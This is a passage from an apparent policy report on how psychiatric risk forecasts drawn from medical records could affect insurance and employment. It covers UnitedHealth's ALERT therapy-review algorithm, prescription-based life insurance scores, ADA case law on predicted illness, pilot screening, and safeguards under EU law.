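The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008 also bars most health plans from limiting mental health care more strictly than comparable medical care. In May 2025, federal agencies said they would not enforce the requirements added to the parity rules in 2024, but the law and the older rules still apply.

| Type of American insurance | Can a person's health affect acceptance or price? | Does the federal parity law limit how the insurer reviews care? |
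|---|---|---|
| Individual and small-employer health plans | No | Yes |
| Large-employer health plans | Not for one person, though a group's claims can raise the price for the whole group | Yes, if the plan covers mental health |
| Medicaid plans run by private insurers | No | Yes, with states supervising |
| Medicare Advantage (private plans, mainly for people over 65) | No | No |
| Short-term health plans | Yes, where states allow them | Generally no |
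| Life, disability and long-term care insurance | Yes, within limits | No |

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information in underwriting, including genetic tests and the illnesses of relatives. The bipolar disorder of Nora's uncle counts as genetic information, so the act would apply if a health insurer used a billing code for family history of mental illness. The act does not cover a score based only on Nora's own insomnia, antidepressant and panic attack. The Affordable Care Act closes most of this gap for health insurance. Neither law covers life, disability or long-term care insurers.

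State laws generally let those insurers treat people differently if they differ in actual risk. The Americans with Disabilities Act has a similar exception. Many disability policies sold through employers stop paying after 24 months if the disability is psychiatric but continue for years if it is physical.

In Britain, too, underwriting matters mostly for life insurance and policies that replace lost income, because everyone can use the National Health Service. An insurer may charge a disabled person more if doing so is reasonable and based on relevant information from a reasonable source. Under a code agreed with the government, insurers do not ask for the results of predictive genetic tests, except for Huntington's disease on life policies above £500,000. The code does not cover scores made from medical records, because they are not genetic tests.

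Australian law also allows insurers to discriminate on the basis of disability if they reasonably rely on statistics. In 2015 a tribunal in Victoria ruled against the insurer QBE, which had refused to pay a student's claim after she developed depression and cancelled a school trip. Her travel policy excluded all mental illness, and QBE could not show that it had based the exclusion on adequate data. The ruling protects people from unsupported assumptions about mental illness. However, a prediction model produces the kind of statistics that such a law requires, so an insurer with a good model might find discrimination easier to defend.

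### UnitedHealth and the limits on therapy

Because American health insurers can no longer refuse people cover or charge them more because of their health, they have a stronger reason to control costs by limiting care. *How UnitedHealth's Playbook for Limiting Mental Health Coverage Puts Countless Americans' Treatment at Risk* (Waldman, 2024), a ProPublica investigation, describes the best-documented case. A company that later merged into UnitedHealth had built a set of algorithms called ALERT to find patients at risk of suicide or substance use. UnitedHealth began using ALERT to find patients who seemed to be getting too much therapy. Ed Jones, who helped develop the system, told ProPublica that this was "perverting a process that was really pretty good".

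ALERT searched claims and clinical data and flagged up to 15% of patients in outpatient care. More than 20 sessions in six months could trigger a flag, a limit that a patient in weekly therapy would reach in about five months. A "care advocate", a licensed clinician who worked for the company, then phoned the therapist to ask whether the treatment was necessary. If the advocate and therapist could not agree on a change, a psychologist reviewed the case and could stop payment. Regulators alleged that the company pressed advocates to cut back treatment or send it for review in 20% of cases, and that reviews usually took less than 12 minutes.

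The California Department of Managed Health Care acted first. Its *Focused Survey of Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act Implementation* (2018) compared files on mental health and medical care from 2016. ALERT appeared in five of the six files on mental health office visits, while medical groups had automatically approved eight of 14 medical office visits. Staff at Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages mental health care, called ALERT a "patient advocacy system" but admitted that it used claims to control care. For medical care, the insurer used claims to find people who had missed preventive care or might benefit from a case manager. The department found that the insurer had broken the parity law.

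In 2020, Massachusetts settled with Optum and Harvard Pilgrim, a health insurer whose mental health benefits Optum managed. The state alleged in the Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* that the reviews violated the parity law, and both companies denied it. The settlement allowed them to keep using ALERT but barred them from denying routine therapy, and barred reviewers from suggesting to therapists that a denial was possible. It defined ALERT as any such algorithm, "however named", so the companies could not avoid the restrictions by renaming the program. The agreement covered only Harvard Pilgrim's commercial members in Massachusetts.

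New York and the US Department of Labor sued UnitedHealth in August 2021. According to ProPublica, they found that the company had denied more than 34,000 therapy sessions in New York, worth $8 million, between 2013 and 2020. UnitedHealth had calculated that each use of its ALERT program saved about $330 per member. In their complaints, as summarised in Manatt's *Mental Health Parity Update*, New York and the department called the program "broader and more aggressive" than its medical equivalents.

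The company settled at once. *United Behavioral Health, United Healthcare Insurance Co. plans to pay $15.6M*, from the U.S. Department of Labor, reports $13.6 million in payments to patients and about $2.1 million in penalties. The Kennedy Forum's *A Breakdown of UnitedHealthcare’s Recent Parity Settlements* explains that these sums also cover a separate practice, paying some out-of-network therapists less. *New York attorney general awards $13.6M to consumers denied mental healthcare coverage*, from Becker's Payer Issues, reports that almost $8 million went to more than 20,000 New Yorkers.

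ProPublica wrote that ALERT had been "deemed illegal in three states" by the end of 2021. That fairly describes what the authorities concluded, but only California issued a formal finding. In the other two cases, the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the question. UnitedHealthcare's *NYAG and United Behavioral Health Outpatient Services Settlement Information* says that the company denied New York's allegations. In answers published with those of CMS (2024), the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the Labor Department told ProPublica that it had determined that the company broke the law. The department said it accepted a settlement because it considered paying patients more important than winning a judgment.

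### What continued after the settlements

The Labor Department obtained nationwide changes for health plans that employers fund themselves, but it has no power over Medicaid. ProPublica found that Optum was running a similar program, Outpatient Care Engagement, for about 20 state Medicaid programs. Outpatient Care Engagement flagged patients who had more than 30 sessions in eight months, or two a week for at least six weeks. The advocates used nearly the same script and called from the same phone number. Internal documents estimated that the wider strategy would contribute to savings of up to $52 million.

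Optum (2024) replied that the new program was "separate and distinct" from ALERT. It said that therapists could decline to take part in one part of the program and that the conversations in that part could not lead to a denial. Tennessee's Medicaid program told ProPublica the same. The other part reviewed whether care was medically necessary, but Optum said that these reviews applied to non-routine services and complied with the parity law.

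The records ProPublica obtained conflict with part of that reply. They show Optum also reviewed routine therapy for people enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid in about 18 states, where the federal parity law does not apply to their plans. Jordan Bracht, a therapist in Oklahoma, treated two such patients twice a week for dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct identities. A care advocate left a message saying the case would go to a reviewer if Bracht did not call back within a week. Bracht said many of her clients were suicidal and would need hospital care if she cut their sessions.

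It is hard to tell how much has changed since 2024. A later investigation by the California Department of Managed Health Care, covering June 2022 to May 2024, found 11 violations in areas including care review, but did not attribute them to ALERT. The Massachusetts examiners reported in 2026 that UnitedHealthcare had parity policies, but they did not test whether it followed them. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported in November that the company's own audit examined how it writes its medical policies but not how it applies them.

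Since 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician, not an algorithm, make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. ALERT might have met that requirement, because psychologists made its final decisions. Its algorithm influenced care earlier, by selecting whose treatment the psychologists would question.

ALERT counted past therapy sessions and did not forecast illness, so the case is not evidence that an insurer has denied care because of a predicted disorder. The regulators also did not address in court whether each denial was medically wrong. Some patients went into hospital after losing therapy, but that alone does not prove the denials caused their admissions.

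The case does show that an insurer can turn a system for finding people in danger into one for cutting the cost of their care. The change required no new data, and no additional staff needed access to the existing data. A program that predicts suicide attempts could change in the same way, especially if its managers learned that flagged members were expensive.

The evidence that forecasts affect coverage is more direct in physical rehabilitation. In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman reported on companies that predict how much therapy Medicare Advantage patients will need after an illness or injury. A patient advocate told them that insurers treated the prediction as a "hard-and-fast rule". Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* describes a class action, filed in November 2023, that accuses UnitedHealthcare of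 using a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients. A psychiatric forecast could limit care in the same way if an insurer used it to set the expected length of treatment.

Insurers can also profit from making members look sicker. In May 2026 Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare over a plan for older people on Medicaid, which pays the insurer more for members with mental health or addiction diagnoses. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges in *AG Campbell Sues United Healthcare for Defrauding MassHealth Out of $100 Million* (2026) that the company reported depression or anxiety in members who had no such diagnosis or treatment. If the allegation is true, some members have false psychiatric diagnoses in their records, and a prediction model that later used those records could treat the diagnoses as real.

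### Prescription histories in life insurance

Life insurers buy scores that affect underwriting. *Expanding life insurance coverage with confidence*, from the consulting firm Milliman, traces the practice to the early 2000s, when an emergency doctor looking for a patient's history realised that pharmacy records could reveal it. Milliman sells the resulting product as IntelliScript. CFPB's *Milliman IntelliScript*, a page from the US consumer finance agency, says that the company collects records of applicants' prescription purchases to estimate their risk of death and supplies risk scores for underwriting.

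The method resembles how an algorithm scores claims for psychiatric risk. Writing for RGA, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), Cusumano, Johnson and colleagues explain that these systems commonly score each prescription by the severity of the condition it usually treats. An RGA study of mortality describes an IntelliScript ranking that labels drugs green, yellow or red according to the illness they suggest. Such scores can be wrong because one drug can treat several conditions. Doctors prescribe some antidepressants for pain or poor sleep, and they sometimes prescribe quetiapine, a drug for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, for insomnia.

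The scores can now draw on medical claims and credit records as well as prescriptions. Hannover Re (2023) reports that many life insurers use a Milliman product containing up to seven years of medical billing codes, which Hannover Re tested on 25,000 applicants to 25 insurers. Munich Re's *Stratifying mortality risk by combining prescription drug history and medical claims records* assessed a score on data from 42 million applicants, mostly for life insurance but also for disability, long-term care and other cover. Munich Re's *Milliman Irix® Risk Score 3.0 with Medical Data and Credit Data* describes a version that adds credit records. These scores predict death, not mental illness, but they can use psychiatric prescriptions and diagnoses.

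Applicants usually authorise these searches when they apply, and an insurer can turn away anyone who refuses. According to LTC News' *Prescription Data Reports Can Adversely Impact Long-Term Care Insurance Underwriting Decisions*, a prescription report can determine whether someone qualifies for long-term care insurance and at what price, yet applicants may not see it unless they ask. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission accused Milliman and Ingenix, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that sold similar reports, of failing to tell insurers that they had to notify applicants rejected because of a report. Both companies settled. Applicants now have the right to receive that notice, get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

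Colorado has gone further than most states. A 2021 law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, disability and other traits. Detailed rules have applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to health and car insurers since October 2025. But the law largely exempts medical information directly related to a life insurance applicant's risk of death or illness, unless a model combines it with outside consumer data. A score based only on prescriptions might therefore escape testing, while the version with credit records probably would not.

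### The argument from adverse selection

Insurers have a serious reason to want this information, because it could help them limit *adverse selection*. This occurs when people who know they are at high risk buy more insurance than others, which raises the price and drives lower-risk people away.

Suppose 1,000 people each consider a policy that pays $100,000 if they become too ill to work within a year. The risk is 1% for 900 of them and 10% for the other 100. If everyone buys one policy, the insurer can expect 19 claims and must charge $1,900 per policy to break even, ignoring its other costs. Now suppose the 100 high-risk people know their risk and buy two policies each. The break-even price rises to about $2,640. If half of the low-risk people then decide this is too much and leave, it rises to about $3,770. If the other half leave too, only high-risk people remain, and they must pay $10,000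 per policy.

The argument depends on applicants knowing something the insurer does not. If only the insurer has the score, the 100 have no reason to buy extra policies and the 900 have no new reason to leave, so the price can stay at $1,900. Adverse selection therefore gives an insurer no reason to use a forecast that applicants don't know about.

Competition can produce a similar result. If a rival bought the score and offered the 900 a policy for $1,100, those customers would switch, and the first insurer would have to charge the remaining 100 nearly ten times as much. Each insurer would have a reason to buy the score, even if all would be content without it. A ban covering every insurer would remove this pressure, but a company that promised on its own not to use the score could still lose customers to rivals that did.

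Insurers can reply that applicants usually know about their own mental health. Nora knows about her panic attack and her antidepressant even if she has never seen a risk score. She may also know things that aren't in the claims, such as what she tells her counsellor. This is a good reason for a life insurer to ask about her health, but a weaker reason to add a forecast that gives the insurer information she lacks.

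If a health system contacted Nora to tell her that she had a high risk of psychosis, she might buy disability insurance before any diagnosis. A ban on asking about the forecast would then create the imbalance that insurers fear. The effect would probably be small with current models, because a flag changes the estimated risk so little, but it would grow if the models improved. Most American life insurance policies do not pay for a suicide in the first two years, so a forecast of suicide risk over the next 90 days would add little to insurers' protection.

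### Whether accurate prices are fair

Many insurers consider a price fair if it matches a person's expected cost. An imaginary policy pays $100,000 to anyone who receives a diagnosis of severe mental illness in the year after turning 18. Based on the figures from the Aetna study, the insurer could charge all 10,000 members $670 each. Or it could charge about $1,890 to the 2,015 people whom the model flags and $360 to everyone else, so that each group pays for its own claims. The insurer could argue that a person with a lower risk shouldn't have to pay an extra $310 for someone else's claims.

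Almost all of the flagged people would pay the higher price without being diagnosed that year. That alone does not make the price unfair, because insurers always set prices for groups, and most people who pay more to insure a house in a flood zone are not flooded either. The stronger objection is that people do not choose a high risk of schizophrenia, and those with the highest risk may need insurance most. On this view, insurance exists to share the cost of bad luck, and better forecasts make it less useful to those people.

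Prices based on records can also penalise people for getting help, since those who avoid doctors have fewer codes to raise their risk scores. Cusumano and colleagues found a related problem in life insurance, where people with sparse prescription histories and no drugs for severe conditions could have a risk of death equal to or slightly higher than that of people taking drugs for moderately severe ones.

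Life insurers say that buying records lets them approve healthy applicants quickly, without waiting weeks for a doctor's file. Some people with a past illness may also get a better price when records show steady treatment. Banning insurers from using any health information would remove these benefits and might make life insurance more expensive for most people. Health insurers can manage without basing prices on health partly because governments subsidise premiums, limit when people can enrol and move money towards insurers with sicker members. Life insurance has few comparable supports, so a narrower ban on using predictions of undiagnosed illness would be easier to sustain.

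### What has happened and what people fear

There is no well-documented public case of an insurer refusing someone, or charging them more, because a model predicted a psychiatric disorder, but insurers have been documented drawing the wrong conclusion from a prescription. In 2018 NPR reported that a Boston nurse had been unable to get life insurance because her records showed a prescription for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. She carried it to save other people, but the insurer had treated it as a possible sign of addiction.

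The lack of cases involving forecasts is only modestly reassuring, because insurers keep their scoring methods private and the notice an applicant receives generally doesn't have to explain how a model weighed each drug. An insurer that has never run a psychiatric model could also receive a forecast. With Nora's signed permission, a life insurer could request her hospital file, which might contain a suicide-risk flag. Her right to dispute errors would help if the file listed someone else's antidepressant, but much less if the prescription was hers and the insurer had misjudged what it meant.

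## Discrimination by employers

Most Americans under 65 get health insurance through their own job or a relative's, so employers often share an insurer's interest in what a person's care will cost. Employers also have reason to want a psychiatric forecast because a worker who becomes ill may be absent, work more slowly or need changes to the job. If an employer dismissed Nora because of such a forecast, she could lose her income and health insurance at the same time.

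Nobody appears to have documented an employer refusing to hire someone because a model predicted a mental illness from their medical records. The risk depends on whether an employer can learn of such a prediction and what the law would then allow the employer to do with it.

### When the employer pays the claims

About two-thirds of American workers with insurance through their job are in a self-funded plan, in which the employer pays the medical bills itself and hires an insurer to process them. If Nora worked for such a company and spent three weeks in a psychiatric hospital, her employer would pay most of the bill.

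HIPAA treats an employer and its health plan as separate entities, even when the same people run both. Staff who administer the plan may see identifiable claims only after the employer promises in writing not to use them in decisions about jobs. Another federal law forbids employers to dismiss workers to avoid paying their benefits. But in a small company, the person who handles insurance may also handle hiring, and would know what the claims showed.

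Many of these employers also buy stop-loss insurance, which pays once a worker's medical bills pass a set threshold. The insurer may ask about members with serious diagnoses and set a higher threshold for one of them, leaving the employer to pay more of that person's bills. If it did the same for a healthy worker who was predicted to have high medical costs, the employer would have a financial reason to want that worker to leave.

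Even a large company can expose someone without naming them. In 2014 Tim Armstrong, the chief executive of AOL, explained a cut in retirement benefits by telling staff that the company had paid about a million dollars for the care of each of two "distressed babies". Deanna Fei, whose husband worked there, soon wrote publicly that one of the babies was hers. Armstrong apologised and reversed the cut.

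### What vendors offer employers

By 2016, companies were paying outside firms to search their workers' data for signs of future illness. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Bosses Harness Big Data to Predict Which Workers Might Get Sick*, the firm Castlight tried to predict which women might soon become pregnant by scanning insurance claims for women who had stopped filling birth-control prescriptions and looking for fertility-related searches on its own service. Fox News' *Some companies hiring firms to predict employees disease risk likelihood of pregnancy* reports that Walmart was among the companies paying such firms, and that the firms might encourage workers at risk of diabetes to see a doctor or join a weight-loss program. Workers could generally choose whether to take part, but relatively few knew about the services.

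Becker's Hospital Review's *How companies are forecasting health needs with employee data* describes firms that identified workers who might be considering spinal surgery and suggested a second opinion or physical therapy. This advice could spare the worker an unnecessary operation and the employer a large bill. Castlight Health's *Castlight Boosts Wellbeing Solution with Claims-Based Insights* (2018) describes a later product that uses claims to target health recommendations at individual workers. Employee Benefit News' *This software may predict if an employee is about to get sick* describes another, which forecasts how many of a company's workers are at risk of conditions such as stroke.

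Vendors were also interested in mental illness. A webinar from HERO (2017), an American workplace health association, presented a model for predicting which workers with no mental health claims for two years would make one in the third. The presenters reported 58% accuracy with health plan data alone and 67% after adding a recent health questionnaire. "Accuracy" can mean several things, so it is unclear from these figures how many workers would be wrongly flagged. Workers often fill in such questionnaires for a wellness program, and few would expect their answers to be used to predict mental illness.

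Insurers now promote this kind of prediction directly to employers. Anthem promises them "enhanced employee well-being, lower costs, and higher productivity" in *Meeting The Challenges Of Mental Health Care* (2025). The models come from its sister company, Carelon, and use claims, emergency visits and health questionnaires to predict suicidal events, homelessness, hunger and abuse. Carelon's staff contact members whose "Health Stress Score" is 98 or higher. Anthem also tells employers that monthly behavioural health spending fell by 30% for each member who engaged after an intervention.

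The human resources website of the University of California, Riverside, carries similar material from another insurer. Centene's *Payers as Partners in Suicide Prevention* (2021) describes a suicide model built on members' diagnoses, prescriptions and demographic details. The company says it aims to save lives and to reduce hospital admissions and total medical costs.

Neither insurer describes giving employers the names of flagged workers. Saving money by treating people earlier is a legitimate aim, and a worker who gets help may keep a job they would otherwise have lost. But an employer would also save money if the flagged worker left the company.

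### How a group report can reveal one person

The Wall Street Journal reported that employers are generally not allowed to know which workers a vendor has flagged, and receive only the number at risk. According to JD Supra's *Big data and employee health care*, vendors report only on groups of 40 or more. This protects workers reasonably well if an employer gets a single report, but less well if the employer can compare several.

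Suppose Nora joins a company with 45 workers. The March report shows six people at high risk of a mental health claim, and the April report, after she joins, shows seven. If nobody else has joined or left and nobody else's flag has changed, the manager can work out that the seventh person is Nora.

An employer can also identify flagged employees by subtracting one group's count from another's. Suppose a company of 95 people gets one report on everybody, with 17 flags, and another on the 90 people at its head office, with 12. Both groups are well above the minimum size, but the employer can work out that the model has flagged all five people in the warehouse.

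A manager may also guess wrongly who has been flagged, as neighbours might with a risk map. An employee who cried at work last week could then lose a promotion because a colleague was flagged.

### Other routes to an employer

An employer can buy health data without going through the health plan. Sharona Hoffman (2017), in *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act*, notes that data brokers sell lists of people with depression and other illnesses, and that HIPAA doesn't cover most of these companies. In 2023 Joanne Kim of Duke University reported that 11 of the 37 brokers she contacted were willing to sell data on people's mental health. If an employer orders a formal background report, credit-reporting law requires the worker's written permission, and specific consent for medical information. Many brokers say this law doesn't apply to their marketing lists. An employer could also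 come across stolen records that hackers have published, such as those from the Medibank theft.

The simplest way for an employer to get health information is to ask the worker. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employer can't ask about an applicant's health before offering a job. After an offer, it may require a medical examination and ask for health records, as long as it does the same for everyone entering that kind of job. Some states allow only job-related questions. If Nora signed a broad release, the company's doctor could receive a hospital file containing a suicide-risk flag that she had never seen.

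### Hoffman's argument

Hoffman, a law professor, argues that the ADA would not protect someone whom an employer rejected because of a health forecast. Hoffman reasons that employers have a motive to use such forecasts because they want to avoid absences and medical costs, and some already reject applicants who smoke or are obese. Employers can also learn about workers' health without examining them, through social media, brokers and wellness programs. In 2016, 83% of American firms with at least 200 workers and health benefits had a wellness program.

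Hoffman notes that the ADA protects people who have an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, people with a record of such an impairment, and people whom an employer regards as having an impairment. The last clause is broad because the supposed impairment need not limit the person at all. It excludes only conditions that are both minor and likely to last six months or less.

A forecast, however, concerns an impairment that does not yet exist. An employer can believe that Nora is healthy today and still reject her because it expects her to be ill in five years. She has no disability or record of one, and the employer does not regard her as having one, so Hoffman concludes that the ADA does not protect her. The genetic discrimination law would protect her only if the forecast used genetic information, such as her uncle's illness.

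In the first part of this argument, Hoffman infers that employers could discriminate using the same data that Walmart's vendors used to send workers health advice. The legal part has much stronger support, because courts have since applied the law just as the argument does.

### How courts have treated predicted illness

Ronald Shell had worked at a Chicago rail yard for 33 years when the railway company BNSF took over its operations and invited the staff to reapply. BNSF offered him a job on condition that he passed a medical evaluation, then refused to hire him because of his weight. It feared that he would develop sleep apnoea, diabetes or heart disease and lose consciousness while operating heavy equipment. Shell had none of these conditions, and BNSF did not think he had. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company in *Ronald Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa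 Fe R* (2019), reasoning that "having" an impairment means having it now.

The trial judge had found that BNSF had not shown that severe obesity was dangerous enough to justify its policy. The appeals court did not need to consider that question. An employer that acts on a forecast can therefore win without showing that the forecast is accurate.

At least two other federal appeals courts have reached the same conclusion. In one case, a business owner fired a massage therapist three days before her trip to Ghana because the owner feared she would catch Ebola there.

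In *Anticipating Disability*, Abrokwa (2026) argues that these courts have misread the law. Under a federal statute on interpretation, words in the present tense include the future unless the context indicates otherwise. Congress also meant the "regarded as" clause to combat fears and stereotypes about disability, and an employer who expects a future disability can act on those same stereotypes. Abrokwa warns that the courts' reading rewards employers for discriminating before anyone becomes ill.

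The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ADA in the workplace, took a similar position in Shell's case. It cited its own example of a company that withdraws a job offer because the applicant has a higher genetic risk of colon cancer. The Seventh Circuit answered that the agency's other guidance excludes a predisposition to illness, and that a law's general purpose can't override its words.

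The courts' reading is the more natural one, as Abrokwa partly concedes, but it has a strange result. Nora would be healthier with only a forecast of psychosis than after recovering from a psychotic episode, yet she would have less protection. After an episode, the ADA would protect her, and an employer that thought her dangerous would need evidence about her present condition.

The gap may be narrower for forecasts based on medical records than for those based on shopping habits, because psychiatric models often flag people who already have a diagnosis such as anxiety or depression. An employer that saw that Nora's score reflected a panic attack, and rejected her because of the attack, might be regarding her as impaired now. Abrokwa discusses a woman who had a gene linked to breast cancer but no cancer. An appeals court let her claim proceed because she also alleged abnormal cell growth,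 a present effect. An employer that saw only the words "high risk" could more easily reply that it knew of no existing illness.

Hoffman proposes extending the "regarded as" clause to people whom an employer expects to become impaired. One objection is that this would protect everybody, whereas disability law exists to protect a particular minority. Hoffman replies that the clause already covers healthy people whom an employer wrongly thinks disabled, and that laws against race and sex discrimination also protect everyone. Another objection is that the change would cause a flood of lawsuits, but few workers could prove what data an employer had used. Because this difficulty also weakens the proposal, Hoffman would require employers to disclose in writing when they seek health data by unusual means.

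Some laws already go further than the ADA. According to Abrokwa, California's rules cover conditions that are not disabling now but may become disabilities, and Australia's disability law includes disabilities that may exist in the future.

British law falls in between. *Police officer's 'perceived disability' was discriminatory* (Webber, 2019) describes the case of Lisa Coffey, a police officer in Wiltshire whose hearing loss did not affect her work. Norfolk's police force rejected her because it thought her hearing might get worse, and the Court of Appeal upheld her discrimination claim. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* cites the lower tribunal's warning that there would be a gap in the law if employers could dismiss people before their condition got worse. But Stevens & Bolton's *Direct disability discrimination based on a perceived disability* explains that a progressive condition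 counts as a disability only if it has already had some effect on daily life. The law would therefore probably not protect someone who is predicted to become ill but has no symptoms.

### What hiring experiments show

Experiments suggest that employers would act on psychiatric information if they had it. In a 2016 study, Stijn Baert and colleagues sent three invented applications to each of 288 vacancies in Belgium. One applicant had recently become unemployed, one attributed a year out of work to past depression, and one gave no reason for the same gap. Disclosing the depression cut the chance of an interview by about 34% compared with recent unemployment. This reduction was not significantly larger than the one for an unexplained year, so the gap itself may account for much of it.

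In a 2016 American experiment by Hipes and colleagues using 635 applications, employers responded less often to applicants with a history of mental illness than to those with a physical injury. This suggests that the type of illness also matters.

This is only indirect evidence of how employers would treat a prediction, because the invented applicants disclosed an illness they had already had. Most people who are flagged never develop the predicted illness, and an employer that understood this might ignore the flag. An employer might also react more strongly to a flag than to a past illness, since the past illness may be over and the predicted one would be still to come. To test this, researchers would have to show employers applicants with a risk score but no psychiatric history, and no published experiment appears to have done so.

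### Pilots and other safety-critical work

The argument for sharing psychiatric information is strongest when one person's illness could lead to many deaths. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that two weeks earlier a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but nobody had told the airline. Passengers can't check a pilot's health themselves, and few would put the pilot's privacy above their own lives.

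The US aviation regulator, the FAA, requires pilots to report their psychological conditions, their medications and any visits to health professionals in the previous three years. The FAA relies on pilots to report honestly, because a routine examination can easily miss depression.

In 2019 investigators began checking pilots' health disclosures against other records. *5,000 US pilots suspected of hiding major health issues*, a 2023 Washington Post report reprinted by Gulf News, describes how the VA's inspector general compared a list of veterans with pilot's licences against disability benefit records. About 4,800 pilots were receiving benefits for mental or physical conditions that they might not have properly reported to the FAA, and about 600 of them could fly for passenger airlines. Prosecutors had charged at least ten pilots with hiding such benefits since 2018, and the authorities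 had discovered two of those cases only after the pilots crashed.

The FAA ordered about 60 of the 4,800 pilots, or one in 80, to stop flying because it considered them a clear danger. But according to NBAA (2023), a business aviation association, about 2,250 cases involved recording errors or conditions that the pilots had reported. The comparison identified some unsafe pilots, but a mismatch was a poor sign that a pilot was unsafe, even though it concerned existing conditions rather than predicted ones.

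People who lose privacy through such searches can also have little legal remedy. Vertical Aviation International's *VA Disability Probe Snags Military Veteran Pilots* describes an earlier investigation, begun in 2003, of pilots who claimed Social Security disability benefits. The investigation exposed Stanmore Cooper, who had concealed his HIV infection. A court found that the agencies had broken federal privacy law by sharing his records, but in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not recover damages for emotional distress.

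Strict rules can make flying less safe if they lead pilots to avoid treatment, as many in the 2022 survey admitted doing. Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026) cites an FAA panel's finding that about 20% of pilots and air traffic controllers who report a mental health problem initially lose permission to work. Approval to use an antidepressant can take more than a year. In September 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to encourage earlier disclosure and treatment. The FAA's *Mental Health ARC Final Report* also includes a recommendation on disability insurance. Pilots who can count on an income while grounded have less reason to hide an illness.

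Public safety is a much stronger reason to act on a serious diagnosis, like the Germanwings co-pilot's, than to act on a forecast. Suppose the FAA scored the country's 110,000 commercial pilots for suicide risk, using a model with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95.5%, similar to those in the review by Spittal and colleagues. If 0.01% of pilots die by suicide each year, the model would correctly flag about five of the 11 who would die that year and wrongly flag about 4,950 others. Deliberate crashes are so rare that acting on even the correct flags would almost never prevent one.

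The 4,950 medical check-ups might be a small burden compared with the hundreds of lives at stake if pilots trusted that a check-up would not end their careers. Without that trust, more of them would avoid doctors, and the model would then rate them as safer based on their records.

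## Safeguards: which harm each one prevents and which it leaves

Most safeguards reduce one harm and do little about the rest, and a few make another harm worse. Technical measures protect the records behind the model. Other safeguards change how a programme tests its model, chooses whom to flag and contacts them. Others restrict who may use a risk score and for what. Patients have reason to care how an organisation will use their score, just as pilots might accept a psychiatric check-up if they trusted the regulator not to end their careers over it.

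### Limits on purpose

A purpose limit allows an organisation to use data only for listed reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which created the European Health Data Space, contains one of the most detailed examples. From 26 March 2029, hospitals and other holders of health data will have to supply data such as health records and reimbursement claims to approved applicants. A public body in each country will issue permits for purposes such as research, official statistics and training algorithms.

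Article 54 bans permit holders from using the data to make decisions that harm people and have legal, social or economic effects, including decisions about job offers, exclusion from insurance or credit, and changes to premiums. It also bans using the data for advertising. The public body can revoke the permit of anyone who breaks the rules and try to exclude them from the system for up to five years.

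These bans would prevent much of the discrimination people fear, but they apply only to data obtained through a permit or an approved request. An insurer that scores its members from claims it already holds needs neither, so Article 54 would not stop it from using the scores, though the GDPR and national insurance law would still apply. It is also unclear whether the article covers a company that trains a model under a permit for research and later runs it on its own customers.

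The regulation does more for openness, because it requires the public bodies to publish each application soon after it arrives, and later their decision and reasons. Under such a rule, English doctors' representatives could have read about Foresight before its training began instead of afterwards.

People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but opting out does not affect existing permits. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more. If Nora lived in the EU and opted out in 2030, a project approved in 2029 might still be using her records in 2049. Countries may also let public bodies use the records of people who have opted out, for public health, statistics or important research, if those bodies cannot get the data another way.

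A purpose limit protects people only as long as the authorities follow it. American officials told people who enrolled in Medicaid that immigration officers would not receive their information, but later handed it over.

### Separation, expiry and bans

Separation lets the people who offer care see a person's score, but not those who set prices, review claims or report to employers. HIPAA already requires a barrier between an employer and its health plan. UnitedHealth's use of ALERT suggests that a health insurer needs another barrier inside the company, because UnitedHealth used the same system first to find patients in danger and then to select therapy to question.

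The insurer could make this barrier one-way by letting case managers see claims, which help them notice when a member needs support, while preventing claims reviewers from seeing which members have been flagged. No study appears to have tested how well such barriers work, and managers who oversee both departments can remove them.

Expiry, which means deleting each flag when its prediction period ends, limits how long a mistaken forecast stays on someone's record. Suppose an insurer flags 2,015 of its 10,000 members aged 18 and rescores all of them every year. If half of the flags lapse each year and the same number of new people are flagged, about 6,000 people would have a flag on file after five years if the insurer kept the old flags, compared with 2,015 if it deleted them. The insurer would lose some ability to study its errors, but it could keep de-identified results for that.

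French law offers a precedent for making predictions expire. Since 2022, people applying for mortgage insurance have not had to disclose a cancer if their treatment ended more than five years earlier and they have not relapsed. If an insurer must ignore an illness that a person actually had, it is hard to justify keeping a prediction of one that never developed. But deleting an expired prediction doesn't remove copies that a doctor has pasted into a letter or that another insurer has bought.

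A ban is simpler to enforce than a barrier because the organisation cannot claim that it made the forecast for a permitted use. American law already bans genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment. A similar law for forecasts of undiagnosed mental illness could close the gaps in life insurance and disability law. Insurers would set prices somewhat less accurately, and regulators would have to detect models that reach the same result from prescriptions without calling it a psychiatric forecast. The Massachusetts settlement addressed that problem by covering any similar algorithm, whatever its name.

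### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes "risk assessment and pricing" for individuals in life and health insurance. It also covers systems that public authorities, or companies working for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. An insurer must assess the effects on people's rights before it uses such a system for pricing.

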